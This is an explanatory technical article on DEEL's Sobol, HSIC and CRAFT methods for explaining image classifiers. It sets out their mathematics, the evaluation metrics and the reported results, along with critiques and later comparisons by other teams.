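# Attribution and concept-based explanation methods from the DEEL project: Sobol, HSIC and CRAFT

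## What is DEEL, and what were its researchers trying to explain?

DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning) is a French and Quebec research project on machine learning for critical systems such as aircraft, trains and cars, where a software error can injure people. Between 2021 and 2023, its researchers published three methods for explaining image classifiers. An image classifier is a neural network that gives a picture a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "shovel" or "chain saw". Sobol attribution (2021) and HSIC attribution (2022) estimate how much each region of the picture influences the score. CRAFT (2023) extracts visual features, or concepts, from the network's internal computations and estimates how much each one influences the score.

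### The project and the three papers

DEEL grew out of the difficulty of certifying neural networks. Certification is the formal approval that a safety authority must give before, for example, an aircraft system may fly. Neural networks perform well enough for engineers to consider them for autonomous vehicles, predictive maintenance and medical diagnosis, but their theoretical properties remain poorly understood. IRT Saint Exupéry, a technological research centre in Toulouse, gives this as one reason certification is hard in *DEEL project*. It dates the idea for the project to September 2017 and the start of work to 28 September 2018 in France and 15 May 2019 in Quebec.

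IRT Saint Exupéry puts the project's budget at €30 million and the number of partners at 27, 15 of them from industry. It manages the project with the Toulouse AI institute ANITI and three Quebec organisations, IVADO, CRIAQ and IID. The first phase, from 2018 to 2023, produced more than 80 publications and eight software libraries. A four-year second phase began in January 2024. Certification is still the goal, and the researchers are extending their earlier results to text and to combinations of text and images. IID's *DEEL* dates the first phase in Quebec from 2020 to December 2025, with 6.7 million dollars from public funders and from Thales, CAE, Bombardier and Bell. The next Quebec phase covers 2026 to 2031, and interpretability is one of its four research areas.

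The three papers belong to DEEL but are not its work alone. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Sobol method. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) introduced the HSIC method, and *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022, presented at a conference in 2023) introduced the concept method. All three name DEEL in their acknowledgments. Thomas Fel and David Vigouroux worked on all of them, and each team included people from ANITI, IRT Saint Exupéry and Brown University in the United States. Other co-authors came from Sorbonne University, the car-parts maker Valeo's AI laboratory and the firm Scalian, and Fel also listed the French railway company SNCF as an affiliation on the CRAFT paper. American research agencies paid for part of the Sobol and CRAFT work.

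### The astronaut and the shovel

The CRAFT paper opens with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon. ResNet50, a standard image network, classifies the photograph as "shovel". The network learned its categories from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, so its code contains no rule for shovels that someone could inspect.

An engineer could investigate the mistake by drawing an attribution map, a heatmap that shows how much each region of the picture influenced the "shovel" score. Suppose a perfectly accurate map highlights the astronaut's legs and the ground around them. The engineer would then know which part of the picture mattered, but not which property of it. The texture of the soil, the folds of the fabric or a straight edge that resembles a handle could have raised the score.

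A concept-based method is meant to supply that missing property. Each layer of a network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for an input. A concept is a direction in the space of those numbers that is meant to correspond to a recognisable visual feature. For the astronaut, Fel and colleagues found two influential concepts. They identified one as "dirt", which is common in photographs of shovels, and the other as "ski pants", which people often wear while shovelling snow from a driveway. The training images probably included no astronaut's trousers. These concepts make the mistake easier to understand, but their names are human interpretations, based on the picture fragments that score highly along each direction.

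Fel and colleagues say that attribution methods show "where" a model looks and concept-based methods show "what" it sees there. "Looks" and "sees" are shorthand for influence on a score. The two kinds of explanation can be combined, as in CRAFT, which includes a heatmap for each concept.

### Open and closed models

Explanation methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. Black-box methods need only its inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also need its activations or its gradients, which measure how fast the score changes as each pixel changes.

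The difference matters when the model belongs to somebody else. In the Sobol paper, Fel and colleagues point out that companies commonly use third-party networks through a web interface or on specialised hardware. If the shovel classifier came from such a supplier, the customer could send in altered copies of the astronaut photograph and record how the "shovel" score changed. Only a black-box method would work, because the customer couldn't access the gradients or activations.

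Black-box methods need a lot of computing time because each altered copy requires one forward pass, meaning one run of the model, and an explanation can take thousands of passes. White-box methods are usually much faster but have other weaknesses. A gradient describes how the model responds to infinitesimally small changes around one picture, and it often vanishes when the score is near its maximum. Novello and colleagues add that the choice of layer strongly affects the quality of explanations from methods that use activations.

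Sobol and HSIC are black-box methods, while CRAFT is white-box because it splits the network at some layer and works on the activations there. A customer with a closed model can therefore use Sobol or HSIC to find the influential regions, but cannot use CRAFT to find out what in those regions mattered.

### The methods used for comparison

The DEEL researchers compared their methods with several older ones, including two black-box methods, Occlusion and RISE. Occlusion, the simplest of the older methods, covers one region at a time with a uniform patch and records the effect on the score. It can miss regions that matter jointly. For example, hiding only one eye or only the mouth may barely change the score for a face, while hiding both changes it a great deal. RISE covers many random regions at once and averages the masks, giving more weight to those under which the score stayed high. Its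 developers recommend about 8,000 forward passes per picture.

Among the white-box methods, Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from a blank image to the real one. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight each of a layer's activation maps by its importance for the category, then sums the weighted maps into a coarse heatmap.

The main precedents for concept-based explanation are TCAV and ACE. TCAV requires the user to collect example pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and then estimates how sensitive the model's output is to the corresponding direction in the activations. ACE finds concepts without hand-picked examples by cutting pictures of one category into segments and grouping the segments with similar activations. However, each segment can belong to only one group, and ACE needs rules of thumb to discard stray segments.

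### How to test an explanation

A heatmap can look convincing and still be wrong about the model. One common test, the pointing game, uses photographs in which people have drawn a box around each object. It counts how often the heatmap's highest-scored pixel for a category lies inside the box for that category.

Agreement with the boxes does not establish faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. The test assumes that models rely on the same regions as people do. Suppose that a network recognises shovels mostly by winter trousers. On a photograph of somebody clearing snow, a faithful map would highlight the trousers and score no point, while a map that outlined the shovel would score a point but mislead the engineer. The test also fails when the model is wrong, which is when an engineer most wants an explanation. In the astronaut example, there is no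 shovel to put a box around.

In the Sobol paper's results on the photograph collection Pascal VOC, a dummy method that always pointed to the centre of the picture was right 69.6% of the time. It used no information about the model, yet it beat DeconvNet, an established white-box method, on both networks in the comparison.

Deletion avoids human annotations. It removes the highest-scored pixels first, replaces them with a baseline such as grey, and tracks the model's score for the category. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly. DEEL, in *Deletion*, defines the result as the area under the resulting curve, so lower is better. Here is an invented example with two maps of the astronaut picture, in which the probability of "shovel" starts at 0.80:

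| Share of the picture removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, following map A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Probability, following map B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The area under each step is its width times the average of the probabilities at its two ends. Adding these areas gives 0.25 × (0.55 + 0.20 + 0.075 + 0.025), or about 0.21, for Map A and 0.25 × (0.75 + 0.60 + 0.35 + 0.10), or 0.45, for Map B. Map A scores better because it ranked the influential pixels higher.

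The score depends on the ranking of a map's values, not their size, so doubling every value leaves it unchanged. It also depends on the step size. Map A would get 0.25 with two steps of 50% instead of four of 25%. A Deletion score is also hard to interpret without knowing the model. When Fel and colleagues removed pixels at random, they got 0.235 on ResNet50V2 and 0.124 on EfficientNet, so a score of 0.12 is good on ResNet50V2 but about the same as chance on EfficientNet.

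Insertion reverses Deletion by starting from a blank or grey image and adding the highest-scored pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better. Fel and colleagues preferred Deletion for their main comparison because the first few pixels added have a disproportionate effect on an Insertion score. Novello and colleagues suggest that Deletion favours maps that pick out a small region sharply, while Insertion favours maps that also cover secondary regions. A method can therefore do well on one metric and badly on the other partly because of the shape of its maps.

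The last test, µFidelity, uses the size of the values in a map as well as their order. It picks random sets of image patches, blanks out each set, and checks whether the score drops more for sets with a higher total attribution. In the notation of DEEL's *MuFidelity* page, slightly simplified,

$$\mu F = \mathrm{Corr}_{|S|=k}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} g_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{S \to 0})\Big)$$

where $g_i$ is the attribution of patch $i$, $f(x)$ is the model's score for the picture, and $f(x_{S \to 0})$ is its score once the $k$ patches in the set $S$ take the baseline value. A correlation of 1 would be perfect. By default, DEEL's software divides the picture into a 9 × 9 grid and tries 200 random sets, each covering 20% of the picture. The estimates are noisy (Novello and colleagues put the variance at typically about 20%), so small differences between methods carry little weight.

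The outcome of all three of these tests can depend on whether researchers track the model's raw score or first convert it into a probability, and there seems to be no consensus on which is right. DEEL acknowledges in its metrics documentation, *API*, that this choice affects which methods rank best.

### Xplique and the test data

Sobol, HSIC and CRAFT are all included in Xplique, DEEL's open-source Python toolbox. Thomas Fel started it as a side project, and other members of DEEL joined in. *Xplique* (Fel, Hervier and colleagues, 2022) describes a library with more than 14 attribution methods, a module for concepts and another for feature visualisation, which generates images that strongly activate a chosen part of a network. By April 2024, two of its developers were presenting Sobol, HSIC and CRAFT as new features (Hervier and Poché, 2024). In the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*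 (2025), Fel counted more than 50 explainability papers whose methods the toolbox implements.

The entry for version 1.4.0 in the software catalogue PyPI, *Explanations toolbox for Tensorflow 2*, lists Sobol, HSIC and CRAFT alongside Occlusion, RISE, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and TCAV, with ACE still in progress. It also lists Deletion, Insertion and µFidelity. Occlusion and RISE accept any function that turns inputs into scores, so a programmer could wrap a supplier's web service in such a function. For Sobol and HSIC, the entry mentions only TensorFlow and PyTorch models, which is a little surprising because the mathematics of both methods suits a closed model. Using them on one may take some extra programming.

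DEEL's industrial partners build aircraft and trains, but none of the three teams tested its method on data from those industries. The Sobol experiments used photographs from the public collections ImageNet, Pascal VOC and MS COCO, and film reviews from the website IMDB to test the method on text. Novello and colleagues used ImageNet and MS COCO. The CRAFT team used ImageNet and, for its study with human participants, added pictures of huskies, wolves and leaves. DEEL has, however, released an aeronautical dataset called LARD, which contains more than 17,000 synthetic images of runways from the air and over 1,800 annotated pictures from real landings.

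## How do the Sobol and HSIC methods find the image regions that matter, and how well?

Sobol and HSIC attribution both start by running the model on many altered copies of the image. For each copy, a program hides or dims a random selection of patches on a grid, then records which patches it changed and the model's score for the category being explained. Sobol attribution then estimates how much of the variance in the scores each patch accounts for, while HSIC attribution estimates how strongly the scores depend on each patch. Both statistics come from global sensitivity analysis, a branch of applied mathematics that engineers and physicists use to find out which inputs most affect the output of a complex simulation.

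### How Sobol attribution splits the variance

Fel and colleagues use an 11 × 11 grid, which gives $d = 121$ patches. Each patch $i$ gets a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1. At 1 the patch stays as it is, at 0 it takes a baseline value such as black, and in between it fades towards the baseline:

$$\Phi(x, M) = x \odot M + (1 - M)\mu$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $\mu$ is the baseline, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Because the $M_i$ are independent, the variance of the model's score $f$ splits into one part for each patch, one for each pair of patches, one for each triple, and so on:

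$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \sum_i V_i + \sum_{i<j} V_{ij} + \dots + V_{1,\dots,d}$$

The first-order Sobol index of patch $i$ is $V_i$ divided by the whole variance. The total index adds the shares of every pair, triple and larger group that includes the patch. Both have a second form that avoids listing the groups:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[f \mid M_i])}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}, \qquad S_{T_i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid M_{\sim i})]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

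where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the patches except $i$. The total index is therefore the share of variance that remains, on average, once every other patch is fixed. A large gap between a patch's two indices means that it acts mostly in combination with others. The Sobol heatmap shows the total indices.

To estimate them, the program draws two independent sets of $N$ masks, A and B. For each patch it also builds a set $C^{(i)}$, which copies A but takes its values for patch $i$ from B. The Jansen estimator of the total index is

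$$\hat S_{T_i} = \frac{1}{2N\hat V}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(f(A_j) - f(C^{(i)}_j)\big)^2$$

where $\hat V$ is the variance of the scores under A. The two pictures in each term differ only in patch $i$, so their scores differ only if that patch matters in that setting. The factor of one half is there because two independent draws of a quantity have an expected squared difference of twice its variance. For the first-order index, the program compares $C^{(i)}$ with B, which have only patch $i$ in common, and subtracts half the mean squared difference from $\hat V$.

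Sets A and B need $N$ forward passes each, as does each of the $d$ sets $C^{(i)}$, for a total of $N(d+2)$. With $N = 32$, that makes 32 × 123 = 3,936 passes, about half of what RISE's developers recommend. Fel and colleagues can use so few masks because they draw them from a quasi-random sequence, which covers the range of possible masks more evenly than ordinary random numbers do.

Sobol indices are never negative, so the heatmap does not distinguish a patch that raises the score from one that lowers it. A dog in the picture could get a high value in an explanation of "cat" because hiding the dog makes "cat" more likely. The signed variant hides each patch once by itself and makes that patch's total index negative if the score rises.

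### How HSIC attribution measures dependence

Novello and colleagues use simpler masks. On a 7 × 7 grid, each patch is either fully visible or black, with probability 1/2. For $p$ masks, the estimate for one patch is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{(p-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

$K$ is a $p \times p$ table with a 1 where two masks agree on the patch and a 0 where they disagree. $L$ is a table of the same size, with entries near 1 where the model's scores for two masks are similar and near 0 where they are very different. Multiplying by $H$ subtracts the row and column averages, and taking the trace (tr) multiplies the two centred tables entry by entry and sums the results. The sum is large if masks that agree on the patch also tend to produce similar scores, and close to zero if the patch has no bearing on the score.

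HSIC can detect effects that a first-order Sobol index misses. For example, a patch that changes the spread of the scores but not their average has a first-order index of zero and a positive HSIC.

The same $p$ scores are used for every patch, so the method needs $p$ passes however fine the grid is. Novello and colleagues tested an "efficient" version with 764 passes and an "accurate" one with 1,536. They calculate that Sobol indices need $d+2$ times as many passes for the same order of error, but that factor depends on how the indices are estimated. GATSBII's *ANR Project*, the web page of a French research project on sensitivity analysis and explainability, lists a 2026 journal article by Sébastien Da Veiga and colleagues on estimating Sobol indices of any order from a single sample of inputs and outputs. If such an estimator works for image masks, HSIC would lose much of its theoretical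 advantage in the number of passes.

HSIC can also measure how much a particular pair of patches matters jointly. The program treats the pair as one variable with four states, computes its HSIC and subtracts the HSIC of each patch alone. This gives a clean answer only if the kernel, the function that fills the table $K$, has a special form. Da Veiga had worked out the general condition, and Novello and colleagues derived the version for masks that hide each patch with probability 1/2:

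$$k(m, m') = \prod_{i}\Big(1 + \delta(m_i = m'_i) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)$$

The product runs over the patches in the group, and $\delta$ is 1 if the two masks agree on patch $i$ and 0 otherwise.

Novello and colleagues use a function of three inputs to show why the kernel's form matters. The function outputs 1 only if the first input is low and exactly one of the other two is high. With an ordinary kernel, the joint HSIC was 0.0136 for the first and second inputs, which do not interact as a pair, and only 0.0029 for the second and third, which do. With a kernel of the right form, the measured interaction was close to zero for the first and second inputs and about 0.0008 for the second and third.

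### An example with two patches

A simple example is a picture with two patches, each visible with probability 1/2, and a model whose output is 1 only when both are visible and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 in a quarter of cases, so its variance is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. The average output is 1/2 when the first patch is visible and 0 when it is hidden, and the variance of those two averages is 1/16. The first patch's first-order index is therefore (1/16) / (3/16) = 1/3. The second patch's index is also 1/3, so the remaining 1/3 comes from their interaction, and each patch has a total index of 2/3.

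The simplest kernels for HSIC are 1 for equal values and 0 for unequal ones. With these kernels, HSIC is the sum, over the four combinations of patch state and output, of the squared gap between the actual probability and the probability under independence. The probability that the first patch is visible and the output is 1 is 1/4, but under independence it would be 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The gap is 1/8 in all four combinations, so the HSIC is 4 × 1/64 = 1/16. With the interaction kernel, the pair has a joint HSIC of 5/32. Subtracting 1/16 for each patch leaves 1/32 for their interaction.

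Now suppose the output is 1 when exactly one patch is visible. The average output is 1/2 whether or not the first patch is visible, so the first patch alone gives no information about the output.

| | Output is 1 when both are visible | Output is 1 when exactly one is visible |
|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol index, each patch | 1/3 | 0 |
| Total Sobol index, each patch | 2/3 | 1 |
| HSIC, each patch | 1/16 | 0 |
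| HSIC interaction | 1/32 | 1/8 |

In the right-hand case, a heatmap of single-patch HSIC values would be blank even though the two patches fully determine the output. A map of total Sobol indices would highlight both patches but would not show that they interact with each other.

It is unclear how often this happens in real networks. The interaction kernel can also be used to compute a "total" HSIC that includes a patch's interactions, but Novello and colleagues found that it brought no significant advantage. Pure interactions may therefore be rare in photographs, or at least too weak to change the ranking of patches much.

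### Sobol's results

Fel and colleagues support their use of total indices by comparing them with first-order indices on Deletion, where lower is better. On ResNet50V2, total indices scored 0.121 and first-order indices 0.170, with similar gaps on three other networks. On EfficientNet and MobileNetV2, the first-order maps did slightly worse than removing pixels at random. These results fit the idea that interactions matter, but sampling error could also explain them. The first-order indices of 121 patches add up to at most 1, so they average less than 0.01, and an estimate from 32 masks per set could easily be off by more than that.

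In the pointing game, the unsigned Sobol maps beat RISE on both photograph collections and both networks, taking 6.4 seconds per picture compared with 13.2 for RISE. The signed variant had the best scores on VGG16. Fel and colleagues recommend the signed variant for photographs with several kinds of object, but their results do not always support this. On the difficult Pascal VOC pictures with ResNet50, it scored 73.0%, compared with 80.2% for the unsigned version.

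According to the abstract of the Sobol paper, the method surpasses the accuracy of the best white-box methods. On Deletion, where lower is better, it did so only on ResNet50V2, and narrowly, scoring 0.121 against 0.123 for Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients was ahead on VGG16 (0.095 against 0.109), EfficientNet (0.091 against 0.104) and MobileNetV2 (0.093 against 0.107). Sobol beat the other black-box methods, RISE and Occlusion, on all four networks. On Insertion, where higher is better, it was far behind RISE, with 0.370 against 0.546 on ResNet50V2.

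The claim that Sobol is efficient is better supported. With 1,968 passes instead of 3,936, its Deletion score on ResNet50V2 was 0.123 (lower is better), still ahead of the 0.127 that RISE scored with roughly four times as many passes. With 492 passes, Sobol scored 0.151, which was worse than RISE and most of the white-box methods, though Fel and colleagues call it competitive.

### HSIC's results

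Novello and colleagues compared HSIC with Sobol, RISE and other methods on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The table gives each method's scores for two of the four networks and the time it took to produce one explanation for ResNet50. SmoothGrad is a white-box method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture.

| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Deletion, MobileNetV2 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Insertion, MobileNetV2 | Seconds |
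|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.127 | 0.088 | 0.379 | 0.246 | 0.063 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.096 | 0.386 | 0.258 | 1.024 |
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.115 | 0.554 | 0.443 | 8.427 |
| Sobol | 0.121 | 0.107 | 0.370 | 0.331 | 5.254 |
| HSIC, 764 passes | 0.106 | 0.094 | 0.470 | 0.381 | 0.956 |
| HSIC, 1,536 passes | 0.105 | 0.093 | 0.481 | 0.392 | 1.668 |

HSIC had the best Deletion score of the black-box methods on all four networks, and RISE had the best Insertion score on all four. The efficient version of HSIC was almost nine times faster than RISE and more than five times faster than Sobol. Novello and colleagues write that HSIC also beat every white-box method on Deletion except on EfficientNet, but SmoothGrad scored better on MobileNetV2, with 0.088 against 0.093. The margins of error, 0.003 on each score, just overlap, so the two could fairly be called tied. On µFidelity,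 HSIC and Sobol mostly differed by less than the margin of error.

Novello and colleagues may have copied the Sobol row from the 2021 paper instead of running Sobol again. Its Deletion and Insertion scores match that paper's to the last digit on all four networks, although that paper used 2,000 pictures and most other methods' scores changed. If so, the Sobol maps had an 11 × 11 grid and the HSIC maps a 7 × 7 grid, and grid size affects both tests. When they moved HSIC from a 6 × 6 to a 10 × 10 grid on MobileNetV2, its Deletion score improved from 0.097 to 0.090, but its Insertion score fell from 0.402 to 0.340. Part of HSIC's lead over Sobol on Insertion could therefore come from its coarser grid.

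HSIC scores better than RISE on Deletion but worse on Insertion, which Novello and colleagues attribute to HSIC's sharper maps. Their test on YOLOv4, a network that finds and labels objects in a scene, gave the opposite pattern. On 1,000 COCO pictures, HSIC had the worst Deletion score of three methods, 0.088 against 0.074 for a version of RISE and 0.070 for Kernel SHAP, which estimates each region's average contribution across many combinations of regions. But HSIC had the best Insertion score (0.658) and µFidelity (0.568), and took 34 seconds per picture, against 155 and 192 for the other two. In one picture, YOLOv4 had labelled a zebra as a cat, and only the HSIC map highlighted a real cat in the corner.

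There is much less evidence on interactions. Novello and colleagues show four pictures, chosen by hand because not every picture has significant interactions. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers had a value of 9.2, while the strongest single patch, around the eye and forehead, had 8.2. In the other three pictures, the strongest interaction was a third to three fifths as large as the strongest single patch. A 7 × 7 grid has 1,176 pairs, and the largest of so many noisy estimates will tend to be too high. These examples are enough to show that the method can locate a pair of patches, but not how common or reliable such findings are.

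### Later tests by other researchers

Two teams with rival methods have tested HSIC on newer networks, though neither included Sobol. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared HSIC and RISE at 500 passes each on nine networks, using DEEL's Xplique toolbox and 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures per network. The two methods took about the same time on ResNet-101, 0.90 seconds for HSIC and 0.84 for RISE. HSIC's speed advantage in the 2022 paper therefore came from using fewer passes, which RISE can do too. Even with 500 passes, RISE scored better than HSIC on Insertion for all nine networks. On Deletion, HSIC scored better on five networks and RISE on four.

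HSIC compared less favourably with white-box methods than it had in 2022. Integrated Gradients had a better Deletion score than HSIC on eight of the nine networks, including ResNet-101, where it scored 0.052 against HSIC's 0.087. But Integrated Gradients did poorly on Insertion for most of the networks, and HSIC might have done better with its usual number of passes.

LIMA, a rival method by Chen and colleagues, beat both HSIC and RISE on Deletion and Insertion in every comparison. It searches for the best order for revealing image regions, adding at each step the region that most improves a combined objective. The search took 1,660 passes. Its objective is close to what Insertion measures, so a high Insertion score is not surprising. LIMA does not target µFidelity so directly, and HSIC did better on that metric on three of the five networks with results, scoring 0.581 against LIMA's 0.420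 on ResNet-101.

A year later, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*. On correctly classified pictures, HSIC scored 0.625 and RISE 0.622 on Insertion for ResNet-101, while a greedy search scored 0.841 with about 4,080 passes. Hua Zhang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent. Together they suggest that HSIC is a reasonable choice when few passes are available, but no longer the most faithful black-box method by the usual tests.

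### The objection to masked images

All of these methods depend on the model's response to images unlike those it was trained on. An HSIC mask, for example, blackens about half of the 49 patches. The score might drop because a black square hides a wheel or an ear, but it might also drop because of the square itself. If the baseline is black, hiding a patch that is already black, such as a piece of night sky, changes nothing, so both methods give that patch a value of zero even if the dark sky helped the model recognise the scene.

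Good Deletion scores do not resolve this objection, because Deletion alters pictures in the same way. Novello and colleagues filled hidden regions with black both when making their maps and when testing them. A map that predicts how a network reacts to black squares will score well, even if that reaction has little to do with how the network handles normal photographs.

Fel and colleagues object that Insertion rewards exploring pictures very far from the original, and Novello and colleagues think that the baseline probably distorts its scores. But a picture with half its patches missing is also far from the original. In their experiments on film reviews, Fel and colleagues found that lighter masks worked better. They tested signed Sobol on the language model BERT with a word version of Deletion, where lower scores are better. It scored 0.598 when the masks removed half the words on average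 and 0.527 when they removed only 5%, compared with 0.531 for Occlusion. Lighter masks might also help with images, although HSIC's interaction kernel would then need a different formula.

Both methods work with any change that a mask can control, not just black squares, and Fel and colleagues suggest blurring as an alternative. An engineer could run the analysis once with black squares and once with blur, and trust only the regions that stand out both times. Some choice of replacement is hard to avoid, since estimating what a region contributes requires putting something in its place, and Integrated Gradients also needs a baseline.

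This is a sensible safeguard, but neither team reported such a comparison for images. Blur would not remove the problem entirely, because the masks still treat patches as independent, while the parts of a real scene depend on each other. GATSBII lists statistical dependence between inputs among the open problems of sensitivity analysis and explainability. A program could fill the gaps with realistic content based on the surrounding patches, but it might then restore the feature it was supposed to remove.

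In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked people to click where they expected a model's feature to appear in a new picture, and scored the clicks against RISE heatmaps. Scoring the same clicks against HSIC heatmaps left the broad ranking of six vision models unchanged, so the ranking does not depend on how RISE combines its masks. But RISE and HSIC both hide random patches, so their agreement does not rule out distortion from the hiding itself.

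## How does CRAFT find the concepts behind a classification?

CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization) breaks a network's activations into a small set of recurring parts, called concepts. To explain why ResNet50 classified a picture of an astronaut on the Moon as a "shovel", CRAFT first learns concepts from many pictures that the network classifies as "shovel", because a single picture cannot show which parts recur. It then estimates how much of each concept the astronaut picture contains, how strongly each concept affects the "shovel" score, and where in the picture it appears. The two most influential concepts were ones that Fel and colleagues named "dirt" and "ski pants".

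### Building a bank of concepts

Fel and colleagues select pictures by the network's prediction, whatever label people gave them, because they want to know what the network responds to rather than what people mean by "shovel". Using only correctly classified pictures would also hide the network's mistakes. It would exclude photographs like the astronaut's, which provide some of the evidence that the network confuses trousers with shovels.

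The program then cuts the pictures into crops and enlarges each one to the network's input size. A crop may show just a trouser leg or a stretch of soil. The Xplique documentation gives a default crop size of 64 by 64 pixels, about 8% of the area of a typical 224-pixel picture. Modern networks are often trained on crops, so these inputs should be more like their training data than pictures with blacked-out regions are.

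The user splits the network into two functions. The function $g$ turns a picture into activations at some layer, and $h$ turns those activations into category scores. For each crop, the program averages the activations over all positions, which leaves one number per channel. (A channel is one of the features that the layer computes at every position.) With $n$ crops and $p$ channels, the result is an $n \times p$ table $A$. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) approximates this table by a product of two smaller ones:

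$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - UW^{\mathsf T} \rVert_F^2$$

The expression between the bars is the error, and the program minimises the sum of its squared entries. Each of the $r$ columns of $W$ is a concept, written as a list of $p$ activation values. Each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one crop. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts in their experiments, but the user can choose another number.

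Nothing in $U$ or $W$ can be negative, so concepts can only add to each other. This tends to make the concepts recognisable parts, with many amounts at zero. To interpret a concept, a person looks at the crops that contain the most of it. For the category "chain saw", Fel and colleagues identified the engine, the saw blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

Here is a small example with three channels and two concepts, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). A picture that contains one unit of each has the activation (2, 3, 2). To recover the amounts from the activation, the program solves a non-negative least squares problem:

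$$\min_{u \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert g(x) - uW^{\mathsf T} \rVert^2$$

CRAFT looks for the non-negative amounts $u$ of the concepts in $W$ that together come closest to the activation. Here it finds 1 and 1, which match the activation exactly. The concepts stay fixed, so CRAFT can analyse a new picture without repeating the factorization.

This step also limits what the shovel explanation can show. CRAFT has to describe the astronaut with concepts from "shovel" pictures, which may include nothing like a spacesuit, so "ski pants" could be just the closest concept available. The error left after the fit gives some indication of how much the description misses.

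### Splitting a concept that is hard to interpret

The choice of layer affects which concepts CRAFT finds. Near its output, a network has to separate the categories, and it tends to merge the activations of pictures within each one. A concept from a late layer may therefore blend several visual features, such as snow, trousers and gloves in a "winter scene" concept.

Fel and colleagues split unclear concepts recursively. They take the 10% of crops that contain the most of the unclear concept, compute their activations at an earlier layer, and factorize those activations. This produces sub-concepts, which the user can split again in the same way. Fel and colleagues point out that older methods already perform one such step, since they group pictures by category and then look for parts at an earlier layer.

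The CRAFT paper presents recursion as a way to find the right level of detail automatically. This is a slight overstatement, because someone still has to choose the starting layer, decide which concepts are unclear and pick the earlier layer. The Xplique documentation lists recursion as part of CRAFT but describes no function that performs it, so users apparently have to select the crops and run the second factorization themselves.

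### Measuring a concept's importance

A concept can account for much of a network's activations on an image without affecting the classification. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of grass in a photograph of a St Bernard. The network may detect the grass but not use it to recognise the breed.

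CRAFT measures importance with total Sobol indices, the same shares of variance that Sobol attribution calculates for image patches. The random masks now scale the concept amounts instead of fading parts of the picture, and $Y$ is the resulting score:

$$\tilde A = (U \odot M)\,W^{\mathsf T}, \qquad Y = h(\tilde A)$$

With 25 concepts and Xplique's default of 32 masks per set, the calculation takes 32 × (25 + 2) = 864 runs per picture. Each run uses only $h$, which can be a small part of the network.

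Suppose the score in the small example is 3 times the first channel plus the second. The concept (2, 0, 1) then contributes 3 × 2 = 6 points and (0, 3, 1) contributes 3. With independent masks $M_1$ and $M_2$, uniform between 0 and 1, the score is $6M_1 + 3M_2$. Each mask has a variance of 1/12, so the concepts account for variances of 36/12 = 3 and 9/12 = 0.75. Dividing by the total of 3.75 gives Sobol shares of 0.8 and 0.2. The first concept contributes twice as many points as the second but gets four times the importance, because variance grows with the square of the contribution.

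Squaring also removes the sign. If the second channel had a weight of −1, the second concept would lower the score by 3 points, but its share would still be 0.2.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues later examined the case where the score is a linear function of the activations, as it is at a network's penultimate layer. They adapted Deletion, Insertion and µFidelity to remove or add concepts instead of pixels, and proved that four methods give the best possible result on all three tests: Occlusion, RISE, Integrated Gradients, and gradient times input. All four rank the concepts in order of their contributions (6 above 3 or −3, for example), and all except RISE also preserve the sign. The theorem does not cover Sobol indices, and the team used Integrated Gradients for the rest of that paper.

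Masking concepts avoids the black squares of the image methods, but some masked combinations may not resemble the activations of any real picture. The calculation also starts from the rebuilt activations $UW^{\mathsf T}$, so it ignores anything the factorization missed.

### Locating a concept in the picture

A concept attribution map shows which pixels affect the amount of one concept. To draw it with a gradient method, the program has to trace how a pixel changes the activations and how those activations change the concept amounts:

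$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial X} = \frac{\partial A}{\partial X}\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial A}$$

Standard software can calculate $\partial A / \partial X$. The other factor is harder to calculate because the concept amounts come from a search for the best fit, not from a simple formula.

The pseudo-inverse of $W^{\mathsf T}$ is a fixed matrix that converts activations directly into best-fitting amounts, but it can produce negative ones. For the activation (2, 0, 0), it gives 0.82 units of the first concept and −0.08 of the second, whereas non-negative least squares gives 0.8 and 0. A negative amount of saw blade has no meaning in CRAFT, and it would also distort the heatmap. A slight change in the activation would change the second amount, so the map for that concept could highlight pixels even though the concept is absent. With non-negative least squares, the second amount stays at zero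 and its map is blank.

Fel and colleagues use implicit differentiation instead. At the best fit, no amount is negative and no small permitted adjustment would reduce the error. These conditions can be written as equations. If the activations change slightly, the amounts must change to keep the equations true, and the implicit function theorem gives the size of that change. The program therefore does not need to retrace each step of the search. The scikit-learn library does not compute all the variables this calculation requires, so the team wrote its own solver.

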